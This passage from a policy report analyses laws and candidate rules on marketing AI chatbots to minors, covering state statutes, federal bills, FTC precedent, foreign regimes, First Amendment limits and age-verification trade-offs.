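In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calls New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, while Gluck warns that several of its categories are broad or undefined. Flattery is one example, since a chatbot tutor that praises a weak essay to keep a pupil trying might or might not be breaking the law.

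Colorado's HB26-1263, signed on 29 May, comes closest to regulating recruitment. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), a company may not give a user it knows to be a minor "points or rewards to encourage engagement" with the chatbot. The advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026) reads this as covering streaks and badges.

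It is less clear whether Colorado's rule covers a reward for advertising the chatbot. Shapes, which gives users virtual gems for posts about the platform, could argue that it rewards the posts, not the chatting. The state could reply that a reward users can spend only on more chatting encourages engagement by design. The state's argument seems stronger, but it would not work against a cash bounty, which a 15-year-old could spend on anything.

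| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051 | Colorado HB26-1263 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start date | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Age | Use device's age bracket or treat all as children | Reasonable check, and a claim to be an adult is not enough | Estimate by commercially reasonable methods |
| Pressure to stay or pay | No spending framed as needed to keep the relationship | No emotional appeals or flattery | No points or rewards for engagement |
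| Advertisements in chats | Labels, and limits on targeting | No specific rule | None in the official summary |
| Promotion outside the product | No specific rule | No specific rule | None in the official summary |
| Enforcement | Prosecutors, and families in some cases | Attorney general, up to $25,000 a violation | Annual reports to the attorney general on the protocol for suicidal users |

New York's attorney general can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, as the federal government did with the diet app Kurbo. This could cost a company that trains on its users' chats more than the fine.

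A separate New York law, passed with the 2026 budget, bans AI companions for minors on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen. The law affects marketing indirectly, because a companion inside a social app can reach the teenagers already there without advertising.

### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills have advanced, but none appears to have become law. The strictest is the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on 30 April 2026. It would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). K-12 Dive reports that it would also require age verification for all chatbot users, with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence. Members of both parties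 introduced a matching bill in the House. The full Senate does not seem to have voted on the GUARD Act yet.

The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, in June. The chatbot section of the version that left committee would have required disclosures, a break after three hours of continuous use and safeguards for mental health, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. These requirements are similar to those in the weaker state laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a competing Senate measure as the main obstacle to the package.

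On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It also approved other bills, and the package would require AI companies to add privacy safeguards for children and offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The main dispute is over whether social media platforms should have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, which senators want and the House version does not include.

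A ban on AI companions for minors, like the one in the GUARD Act, would make it hard to justify advertising them to minors but would not necessarily end the advertising. Joe Camel appeared on billboards when shops could not legally sell cigarettes to minors, and it took a separate agreement to remove him.

In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Google to explain its marketing to children in classrooms, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026). Google's answer could be useful evidence, but the senators' letter does not legally require the company to change anything.

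### What general US law covers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices in almost every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. If a company targets teenagers, the FTC asks what a reasonable teenager would have understood. A paid student who poses as an ordinary fan deceives viewers under this test. The rules on disclosing payments are based on the same test.

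A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. This test resembles the two-part definition of exploitative recruitment used earlier. The test does not depend on disclosure, so the FTC could in principle use it against a romance app that paid for sign-ups by 14-year-olds, even if the app labelled every post as an ad.

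The FTC has twice applied the unfairness test to marketing aimed at minors. In 1997 it accused R. J. Reynolds of using Joe Camel to sell cigarettes to children, then dropped the case in 1999 because the tobacco settlement had achieved most of what the agency wanted. In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney sued NGL, an anonymous messaging app, partly for unfairly marketing it to children and teenagers. According to their complaint, the company sought out popular high-school students to post about the app so that their friends would join. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to minors.

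The NGL case is the closest US precedent for AI companions. It involved an app that was free to download, recruitment through friends, and psychological rather than physical harm. But the case settled, so no court decided whether the marketing alone would have been unlawful. The complaint also accused NGL of sending fake messages and lying about its safety features.

The FTC has to bring such cases one at a time. In the late 1970s it tried to restrict television advertising to children, especially for sugary food. Congress responded in 1980 by barring it from using unfairness as the basis for rules on children's advertising. The FTC can still make rules against deception, but it probably couldn't use unfairness to write a general rule on advertising chatbots to children without new authority from Congress.

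The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) also affects marketing, but only for children under 13. It requires parental consent to collect their personal information and covers any service directed to them, even if the company states a minimum age of 13. Under the COPPA rule as amended in 2025, the FTC can consider a company's marketing materials and plans when deciding whether a service is directed to children. If a study app hired creators to film in sixth-grade classrooms, the FTC could treat that as evidence that the app is directed to children under 13.

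In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children, and how they use advertising and disclosures to tell users and parents about the intended audience and the risks. The answers could show whom the companies were trying to reach.

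The FTC's orders to chatbot companies began a study, not an enforcement case, although the agency can use what it learns to open one. A similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, when a 14-year-old who used Character.AI in 2025 would be an adult.

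State attorneys general can act faster under their own consumer-protection laws. Kentucky's case against Character.AI relies on general law of this kind. In October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, according to ABC News. A judgment in either case could settle how far these laws limit the promotion of a chatbot as well as its behaviour.

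Since 2015, a California statute has also barred websites and apps directed to minors from carrying ads for listed products that minors can't legally buy, including alcohol, tobacco, firearms and lottery tickets. It also bars services from targeting such ads at particular users they know are minors. The list predates modern chatbots and includes no AI products. Even for listed products, the statute applies to the website or app, not to creators paid to promote them.

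### Europe, the UK, China and Australia

The European Union has the most rules that bear on promoting AI products to minors, although few of them mention AI. Platforms may not show minors advertisements based on profiling, but this ban does not cover most paid posts by creators. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors that advise platforms not to switch on built-in AI chatbots automatically and not to encourage minors to use them. Official guidance on promoting chatbots to minors is rare. The guidelines are not binding, and they cover a platform's own features, such as Meta AI inside Instagram, but not a study app that pays students to post there.

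Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age-related vulnerability and materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that played on a child's loneliness to sell upgrades might meet that test. The ban would not cover a human creator who did the same in a video, because the creator is not an AI system. EU consumer law, which covers unfair selling of any product, would apply to the creator.

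The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of this gap. The Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered influencer marketing, addictive design and manipulative interfaces, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the rules are unlikely to apply before 2028.

The UK's advertising code limits how companies can promote a chatbot to children. Advertising to under-16s may not exploit their credulity, loyalty, vulnerability or lack of experience, or make them feel inferior or unpopular for not buying a product. A clip telling 15-year-olds that everyone else in their year is using an AI tutor might well break this rule even if it is clearly labelled as an ad. The code does not protect 16- and 17-year-olds in the same way, and the Advertising Standards Authority cannot fine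 companies that break it. Under a 2024 law, the competition authority can fine companies up to 10% of their turnover for unfair selling. The Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. In February 2026 the government promised to extend it to the rest, but its concern was illegal content, not marketing.

China restricts which AI services companies can offer minors and where companies can advertise. Its rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses other human-like services. China's general advertising law bans commercial advertising in schools, kindergartens, textbooks and exercise books. An AI company could break that law by putting its logo on a worksheet, but the law doesn't obviously prevent a school from adopting the company's software.

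Australia's online-safety codes have applied to AI companions since March 2026. They require services to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm or eating disorders, and breaches carry fines of up to A$49.5 million. Like most of the American laws, they regulate what chatbots produce.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, may do more to limit marketing, although that was not its main purpose. A 14-year-old without a TikTok account no longer has a personalized feed that shows her clips about study apps. But some children have kept accounts by lying about their age, and others can still watch videos without logging in. The ban also doesn't affect school partnerships or referral links from friends.

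## Which rules would curb exploitative recruitment of minors?

Curbing exploitative recruitment would require several rules, because companies reach minors through different channels. Labels help most against hidden promotion on social media. Rules on referral bounties should limit which sign-ups companies may pay for, and rules on school agreements should set contract terms. In the United States, courts would probably accept rules about payments and contracts more readily than rules about what an advertisement may show.

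### Seven candidate rules

A rule that influencers must "be transparent" is too vague to enforce, so each candidate rule in the table is worded so that a regulator could check compliance. The numbers are illustrative. The 15% limit comes from US tobacco rules, which set the same limit on minors' share of an adult publication's readers.

| Rule | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Label in the video | In the first three seconds, on screen and aloud, the creator states that the company is paying them to win customers |
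| Public register | Within a week of the first payment, the company files the accounts it pays, the rates and the scripts, and later adds viewers' ages in broad bands |
| Audience threshold | For a product with a minimum age of 18, the company stops paying for a post, and for remakes of it, once minors exceed 15% of viewers |
| Appeal test | For the same products, paid posts may not use people, settings or themes that appeal strongly to minors |
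| Payment ban | Companies may not give minors money, gifts or credits for promoting an AI product, or pay anyone for a minor's sign-up |
| Companion rule | Companies may pay creators to promote a companion chatbot only in posts that the platform limits to adults |
| School-contract rule | The supplier may not promote itself in lessons, invite pupils to open personal accounts, or turn school accounts into paid ones by default |

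The threshold and the appeal test cover only adult products, because a product made for teenagers, such as an SAT app, has to appeal to them. The school rule is also limited. A school can't remove a chatbot's name, so a contract "without branding" can only stop the supplier from using lessons to promote itself.

### How the rules change three cases

In one hypothetical case, a study app that accepts users from age 13 pays students $20 a post to promote it on new TikTok accounts, and the students hide the payment, much as Jenni's student promoters did. In a second, the maker of an AI agent for adults pays a 19-year-old student $20 for each person who installs it, and one of those people is a 17-year-old first-year student. In a third, a school district gives every high-school pupil a free assistant, and the supplier later invites pupils who leave school to continue with a personal account.

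| Rule | Undisclosed study-app campaign | Campus bounty | Free school licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the video | Viewers learn of the payment, though many may still sign up | Little change: the friend can admit the payment and still collect it | No change: there is no paid post |
| Public register | Investigators can find every account | Investigators can see the price and terms | No change, unless the register also lists school agreements |
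| Audience threshold | No change: the app is open to minors | No change: a private message has no audience to measure | No change |
| Appeal test | No change, for the same reason | Little change: a university stall has no special appeal to minors | No change |
| Payment ban | The company can't hire pupils or pay for their subscriptions, but adults can still post for a fee | The 17-year-old earns the recruiter nothing | No change |
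| Companion rule | No change | No change | No change, unless the licence includes a companion mode |
| School-contract rule | No change | No change | Pupils still use the product, but the supplier can't invite them to become private customers |

Disclosure helps most with the study app, where the hidden payment is a large part of the problem. But in most experiments on disclosure labels, minors wanted the product just as much after seeing one. The register would mainly help people other than the viewers, such as journalists who now have to search TikTok by hand for the accounts. The payment ban would stop companies from paying pupils, but a 19-year-old could still earn a bonus for reaching a million younger viewers.

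A friend who discloses a bounty can still collect it. Saying "I get $20 if you install this" may even persuade better than silence, because installing the app becomes a favour. The 17-year-old needs protection from the incentive, and only the payment ban removes it.

Pupils at the school know which company made the chatbot. They use it because a teacher has set work on it, and a label wouldn't change that. The contract rule would remove the invitation at the end, but pupils would still have the habit they formed over four years.

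The payment ban works only if the company learns a recruit's age before it pays. It could hold each bounty for 60 days, which gives age-prediction software some activity to judge. Suppose the software then identifies 80% of the minors. The recruiter still collects on the other 20%, so a minor is worth $4 on average instead of $20. If the company also deducted $20 for every minor it identified, recruiting one would lose the recruiter money:

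(0.2 × $20) − (0.8 × $20) = −$12

Recruiting an adult would still be worth $18 on average if the software mistook 5% of adults for minors. But students can't easily check their friends' ages, so a regulator might prefer to fine the company, which designs the scheme, rather than the students.

None of the seven rules would stop an adult from posting a labelled clip that frightens pupils with false stories of expulsion. Stopping this would require a rule against deceptive or exploitative messages. Most countries have some form of that rule but seldom enforce it against accounts this small.

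### What the First Amendment allows

US courts protect truthful advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Since *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), they have tested restrictions on advertising in four steps:

1. The advertisement must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. Otherwise it has no protection.
2. The government's interest in restricting it must be substantial.
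3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. Courts look for a reasonable fit and do not insist on the mildest possible rule.

The leading case on advertising and minors is the Supreme Court's *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Thomas F. Reilly* (2001). Massachusetts had banned outdoor advertising of smokeless tobacco and cigars within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. Federal law already prevented the state from applying the ban to cigarettes. The justices accepted evidence that advertising increases demand among minors, including the rise in Camel's share of the youth market from 4% to 13% after Joe Camel appeared. But the ban failed the fourth step of the *Central Hudson* test. The companies calculated that it would prohibit outdoor advertising in 87% to 91% of the state's three largest cities, leaving adults with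 few ways to learn about a legal product.

The Court also struck down a rule that kept indoor advertisements at least five feet above the floor, reasoning that some children are taller than that and the rest can look up. It upheld a rule that banned self-service displays and made customers ask a salesperson for tobacco. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor treated the display ban as a rule about conduct, not the communication of ideas.

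That distinction favours the payment ban, because a company that can't pay for a 17-year-old's sign-up can still say anything it likes about its product. *Lorillard* is less helpful on free accounts. Cigar makers had challenged a ban on free samples, but the Court declined to decide the point because they had not argued it properly.

The appeal test, which would ban marketing that appeals to minors, has the least favorable precedent. In 2022, California banned firearm advertising that "reasonably appears to be attractive to minors". In *Junior Sports Magazines, Inc. v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the ban probably violated the First Amendment. California allows minors to hunt and shoot under supervision, so the ads concerned lawful activity. The state also admitted that it knew of no minor who had unlawfully bought a gun there. The court contrasted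 this lack of evidence with the many studies behind the Massachusetts tobacco rules. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit restated that the law violates the First Amendment.

Minors may lawfully use ChatGPT, Gemini and most study apps, so an appeal test for those products would probably fail in the same way. It isn't illegal for a 17-year-old to use a product just because the company sets a minimum age of 18. Even if a state barred minors from companion chatbots, advertisements that also reached adults would keep some protection, because adults could still use the product. The state would then have to prove that its rule reduced harm, so an experiment with study-app or companion clips would have legal as well as scientific value.

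Courts also disagree about how strict to be. A Texas law, HB 18, limited targeted advertising to minors on social media. *Judge further restricts Texas law limiting kids social media access* (Osibamowo, 2025) reported that a federal judge blocked those limits because he saw no specific interest in removing teenagers' access to "targeted advertising of all kinds". Law professor Goldman writes in *District Court Blocks More of Texas’ Segregate-and-Suppress Law (HB 18)* that the judge applied strict scrutiny, a much harder test for a law to pass than *Central Hudson*.

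In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that the students who had brought the case had no standing to challenge the advertising limits, so it did not decide whether the limits are constitutional. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, reports that the court kept HB 18's main content requirement blocked. The students' group, SEAT, also took a case to the Supreme Court. In its *Application to Vacate Stay of PI* (2026), SEAT objects that the Fifth Circuit treated a Texas law as regulating commercial speech at most, which means a milder test. The same advertising rule might therefore survive in Texas and fail in California.

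| Rule | Probable result in US courts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the video | Survives | Hiding a payment misleads viewers, and misleading advertising has no protection |
| Public register | Probably survives | It requires facts, though publishing creators' names invites objections |
| Audience threshold | Uncertain | Adults lose some advertising, but most channels stay open |
| Appeal test | Probably fails for products that minors may use | *Junior Sports* |
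| Payment ban | Bounty part probably survives; ban on paying minors to post is less safe | The bounty part regulates a payment, while the other part would stop some teenagers from making videos |
| Companion rule | Uncertain | It has the best chance where state law closes the product to minors |
| School-contract rule | Survives if schools adopt it themselves | A customer can choose the terms on which it buys |

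These forecasts are based on cases about tobacco, guns and social media. Other countries have more freedom to restrict this kind of marketing, and the UK already applies an appeal test to gambling ads.

### The privacy cost of knowing who is a minor

Identity checks are the most accurate way to establish age, but users have to reveal who they are, and some adults have no identity document. Software that estimates age from a face is less intrusive but makes mistakes. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, gives a success rate of 99.3% for software from the company Yoti with 13- to 17-year-olds.

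The software's success at identifying minors has to be weighed against the number of adults it wrongly flags. Suppose a service has a million users, 5% of them minors, and the software flags 99.3% of the minors but also wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag about 49,700 minors and 47,500 adults. Nearly half the people asked for further proof would be adults, who would have to hand over a document or lose access.

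Companies also have to store some of the data from age checks, and another company may later buy it, as happened with Character.AI's user records. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a federal bill summary from Senator Curtis's office, describes proposed limits on how companies collect, keep and use this data. The courts have accepted age checks in one setting. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites with sexual material verify that users are adults, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas noted in a later case. A companion app with sexual content resembles those websites more than a homework helper does.

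Companies need less personal data to follow marketing rules than to enforce bans on access, which require them to judge correctly whether each user is a minor. To check whether a campaign is recruiting minors, a company needs only a total count of them, and it can tolerate mistaking some adults for minors and some minors for adults.

### Foreign apps and unseen audiences

A developer abroad can ignore a US or British rule unless someone within the regulator's reach helps to sell the app. Creators are often within reach. A student in Ohio, for example, must follow US advertising rules whoever pays. Apple and Google could also require apps in their stores to comply. But many companion apps run on ordinary websites outside those stores, and a developer who promotes one personally on Reddit pays nobody. Rules about paid promotion would miss some of the cheapest recruitment, as well as clips that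 use artificial creators.

It is also hard to prove who saw a post. Suppose 5% of a study-app account's 2,000 followers are minors, and TikTok shows one of its videos a million times, including 300,000 times to minors. The account would pass a threshold based on followers, and a threshold based on viewers would catch the video only after it had spread. The candidate rule therefore stops payment for remakes, since study-app companies earn most from repeating a successful clip.

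Only TikTok could produce the 30% figure, so a regulator would need legal power over platforms as well as AI companies. Without that power, a study-app maker could truthfully reply that it doesn't know how old the viewers were.

### The case for transparency and parental controls

Ambrose thinks legislators are repeating the mistakes of social media regulation. The ITIF report recommends parental controls, digital literacy lessons, more research, and disclosure when a chatbot's answer contains paid content. It also proposes a "child flag", an optional setting that a parent switches on once per device to tell apps that the user is a minor. It opposes age checks for all users, bans on chatbots for minors and bans on targeted advertising.

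The argument for relying on parents is that families differ, and a feature that harms one child may help another. This is persuasive for settings inside a product, such as time limits, but weaker for recruitment, because parents can't use controls until they know about the account. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) reports that only about half of US parents are aware that their teenagers use chatbots. Ambrose also points out that some teenagers turn to chatbots about matters they feel unsafe raising at home, which is a reason not to make parents the only safeguard.

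The child flag could make a bounty rule easier to follow. A company could refuse to pay for any sign-up from a flagged device, without learning anything else about the user. Ambrose proposes the flag for blocking age-restricted content, so legislators would have to extend it to cover sign-up payments. It would also miss most 17-year-olds who set up their own phones.

Ambrose defends targeted advertising because it pays for free services, which matter most to poorer households. This is a fair point about apps that carry advertisements, such as Character.AI, but it doesn't justify bounties, which pay recruiters instead of funding free access. A small company could reply that paid creators are its only affordable way to compete with Google, whose chatbot is already in schools. That is a good argument against banning paid creators altogether, but a start-up can compete without paying bounties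 for recruiting 15-year-olds.

Ambrose says the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rules have led influencers to label their posts clearly, but the checks in Europe and the UK found much patchier compliance. The ITIF report itself calls warning labels and disclosures "mostly ineffective". Unlike a health warning, a notice that a creator was paid helps viewers judge how far to trust the speaker, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to work much better on minors.

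Ambrose's remaining objections are strongest against bans on use. Banning chatbots for minors would cut some of them off from help at night or in places with few therapists, and would force adults to prove their age. Limits on marketing would do neither, since a teenager who wants a chatbot could still open an account. Ambrose also rejects comparisons with tobacco, because all tobacco is harmful whereas chatbots vary. That is right, but it is a better reason for separate rules for separate products than for no rules.

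### The case for wider limits on AI-driven marketing

Kopp's report for the Center for Digital Democracy, a US campaign group on privacy and digital marketing, starts from the opposite view. Kopp argues that companies now use AI to observe young people, predict what will influence them and adjust the message in real time, and that privacy law misses much of this because the system may never store a record about the child. Kopp wants companies to disclose what their systems are built to maximise and to undergo independent audits. Kopp would also bar them from inferring a minor's emotions to sell something and from targeting advertising at children.

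The most useful proposal for curbing exploitative recruitment concerns what a company must know before a law applies. Many laws apply only when a company knows that a particular user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The CHATBOT Act text published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) would close part of this gap by also counting knowledge implied by objective circumstances. Kopp would go further and require a company whose system reached minors in disproportionate numbers to show that it had taken adequate steps to prevent the prohibited practices.

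A test based on reach would always catch homework apps, since their main customers are of school age. Kopp therefore would ask companies with disproportionate reach among minors to explain it, without treating it as an offence. That seems workable for a company that keeps records. A lone developer with 400 users might find the paperwork harder than the safeguards, so small firms would need a simpler version of the rule.

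Kopp is mainly concerned with advertising that AI systems produce or deliver, but much recruitment to AI products happens in other ways. A ban on inferring emotions would not cover a clip of a student reading a study app's script. A ban on targeted advertising might not cover it either, just as the EU's ban on profiling doesn't. Only Kopp's broadest proposal, a ban on all advertising directed at children, would clearly cover the clip, but it would also forbid a clearly labelled advertisement for a harmless revision tool.

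The broad advertising ban is also the legally weakest part of the framework. Kopp concedes that it is "most open to challenge" and treats a ban on targeted or personalised advertising as the more defensible core. The rest of the framework has stronger legal support. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld California's limits on addictive feeds for minors as rules about how a product works. In March 2026 it held that a law does not restrict speech merely because it covers services that children are likely to use.

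The evidence for Kopp's most alarming claims comes largely from adults, and Kopp says no study has yet tested how persuasive large language models are to minors. Minors may well be more susceptible, but legislators would be acting on an inference. In *Junior Sports*, the Ninth Circuit held that California's restrictions on advertising guns to minors were likely unconstitutional, partly because the state relied on inference instead of evidence.

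Several bills in Congress adopt part of this programme. Senator Markey's office says the *Youth AI Privacy Act* would ban all advertisements to minors inside chatbots. According to its summary, the SAFE KIDS Act would ban advertising to children through chatbots, but the bill text from Senator Curtis's office is narrower, defining "child targeted advertising" as advertising based on activity across different services. Like most state chatbot laws, these provisions do not seem to cover a paid TikTok video about the chatbot.

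### What the companies propose

The companies' own proposals mostly concern safety after sign-up. According to Kopp, OpenAI published a Teen Safety Blueprint in November 2025, offering it to lawmakers as a model, and a Child Safety Blueprint in April 2026. Kopp says the teen blueprint covers harms such as self-harm content, sexual role-play and dangerous stunts, but makes no binding commitment on advertising inside chats or designing for engagement. OpenAI has separately promised not to show advertisements to users it believes are minors, but Kopp says this promise applies to a test phase and no outsider has audited it.

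Two industry bodies have published voluntary guidance. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, part of the US self-regulator BBB National Programs, issued a table of AI risks for brands and policymakers in October 2025. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, wants advertisers to disclose the use of AI only when it "materially" affects authenticity. A script that a chatbot wrote and a real student reads aloud might not meet that condition.

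Safer products could make recruitment less exploitative, because recruitment is exploitative only if it exposes a minor to a harm or cost. Recruiting a 14-year-old to a companion app would matter less if the app could not engage in sexual role-play with her. Companies can also change their products faster than legislatures can pass laws. But OpenAI's blueprints do not affect small rivals that have made no promises, and Kopp argues that lawsuits and the threat of legislation prompted each of OpenAI's steps.

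A company that trusts its age-prediction software could promise now to pay no bounty for any account the software classes as a minor's, and publish the number of such accounts each quarter. Kopp's account of the industry proposals includes no such promise. An honest company would lose little by making it, so a refusal would be a reason to doubt the company's honesty or its trust in the software.

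### Whether each product needs its own rule

Labels and the payment ban suit every product, because hiding a payment or rewarding someone for recruiting a child is wrong whatever the app does. Stricter rules make sense only for some products. Labels do little against the main dangers of companion chatbots, so there is good reason to keep paid promotion of companions away from minors altogether. Assistants have more benefits and reach many more pupils through schools, so contract terms matter most for them.

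For agents such as Muse and Dots, the simplest rule would forbid a company to pay for recruiting users below its own minimum age. The company would have little reason to object, since it has already decided that the product is unsuitable for them. Some companies might lower their minimum age to avoid the rule, but they would then have to meet the duties that chatbot laws impose for younger users.

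Separating the products is difficult. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's 2025 law, which defined a companion chatbot much as SB 1119 does, left companies with general-purpose chatbots unsure whether the law covered them. Ambrose praises a revised Senate bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, for sorting chatbots into tiers.

For marketing rules, a regulator could classify advertisements instead of products. A paid post that offers friendship, romance or emotional support would count as companion promotion, even if the product were a general assistant. Microsoft's videos about asking Copilot for dating advice might need an adult-only setting, while a video about using Copilot to plan a trip would not. The regulator would not have to decide whether Copilot itself is a companion. This approach would miss a companion app advertised as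 a game, so the regulator would still need a list of products that count as companions however their makers describe them.

A legislature could also regulate the product itself, which could make many of the marketing rules unnecessary. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* lists a ban on chatbots for children and a legal duty of care for developers among the options. A ban would still need a marketing rule, as the Joe Camel billboards showed. A duty of care might cover recruitment if legislators wrote it to include how a company finds its users.

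### What a regulator would have to count

A regulator needs figures from before a rule takes effect to compare with the results. Companies already have most of this data.

| Question | Data needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Does paid promotion still recruit minors? | Sign-ups for each campaign, by declared and predicted age | AI company |
| Do minors still see the posts? | Views of registered posts, by age band | Platform |
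| Has the money moved? | Spending on creators, bounties, ambassadors and schools | AI company |
| Do recruits come to harm? | Totals for refunds, disputed charges and sexual-content alerts among minors | AI company |
| Do pupils become customers? | Share of school-leavers who open a personal account within a year | Supplier and school district |

The regulator can receive all of this as totals, without chat logs, and should suppress very small numbers that might identify someone. Spending by channel would show whether a company had simply moved its money to other channels, as cigarette makers did.

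Counting only minors recruited through paid campaigns could make a rule look more effective than it is. Suppose 2,000 minors a month join an app through paid promotion and 5,000 join on their own. After a ban on paid promotion, the figures are 600 and 6,000. Paid recruitment has fallen by 70%, but the total has fallen by only about 6%, from 7,000 to 6,600. Some minors may have joined anyway, and others may have joined through promotion that the company no longer records. The regulator would also have to compare these totals with the app's growth in places without the ban, since the total might have risen there.

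Regulators could test the payment ban without the company's help. One adult tester would become a recruiter, and others would sign up through that person's link with a 17-year-old's birth date. If the company paid the recruiter for 30 of 100 such accounts, regulators could publish the 30% failure rate and measure it again a year later. In a second round, testers would enter an adult's birth date and then use the app like a pupil with homework due, to show how well the company detects minors who lie about their age.
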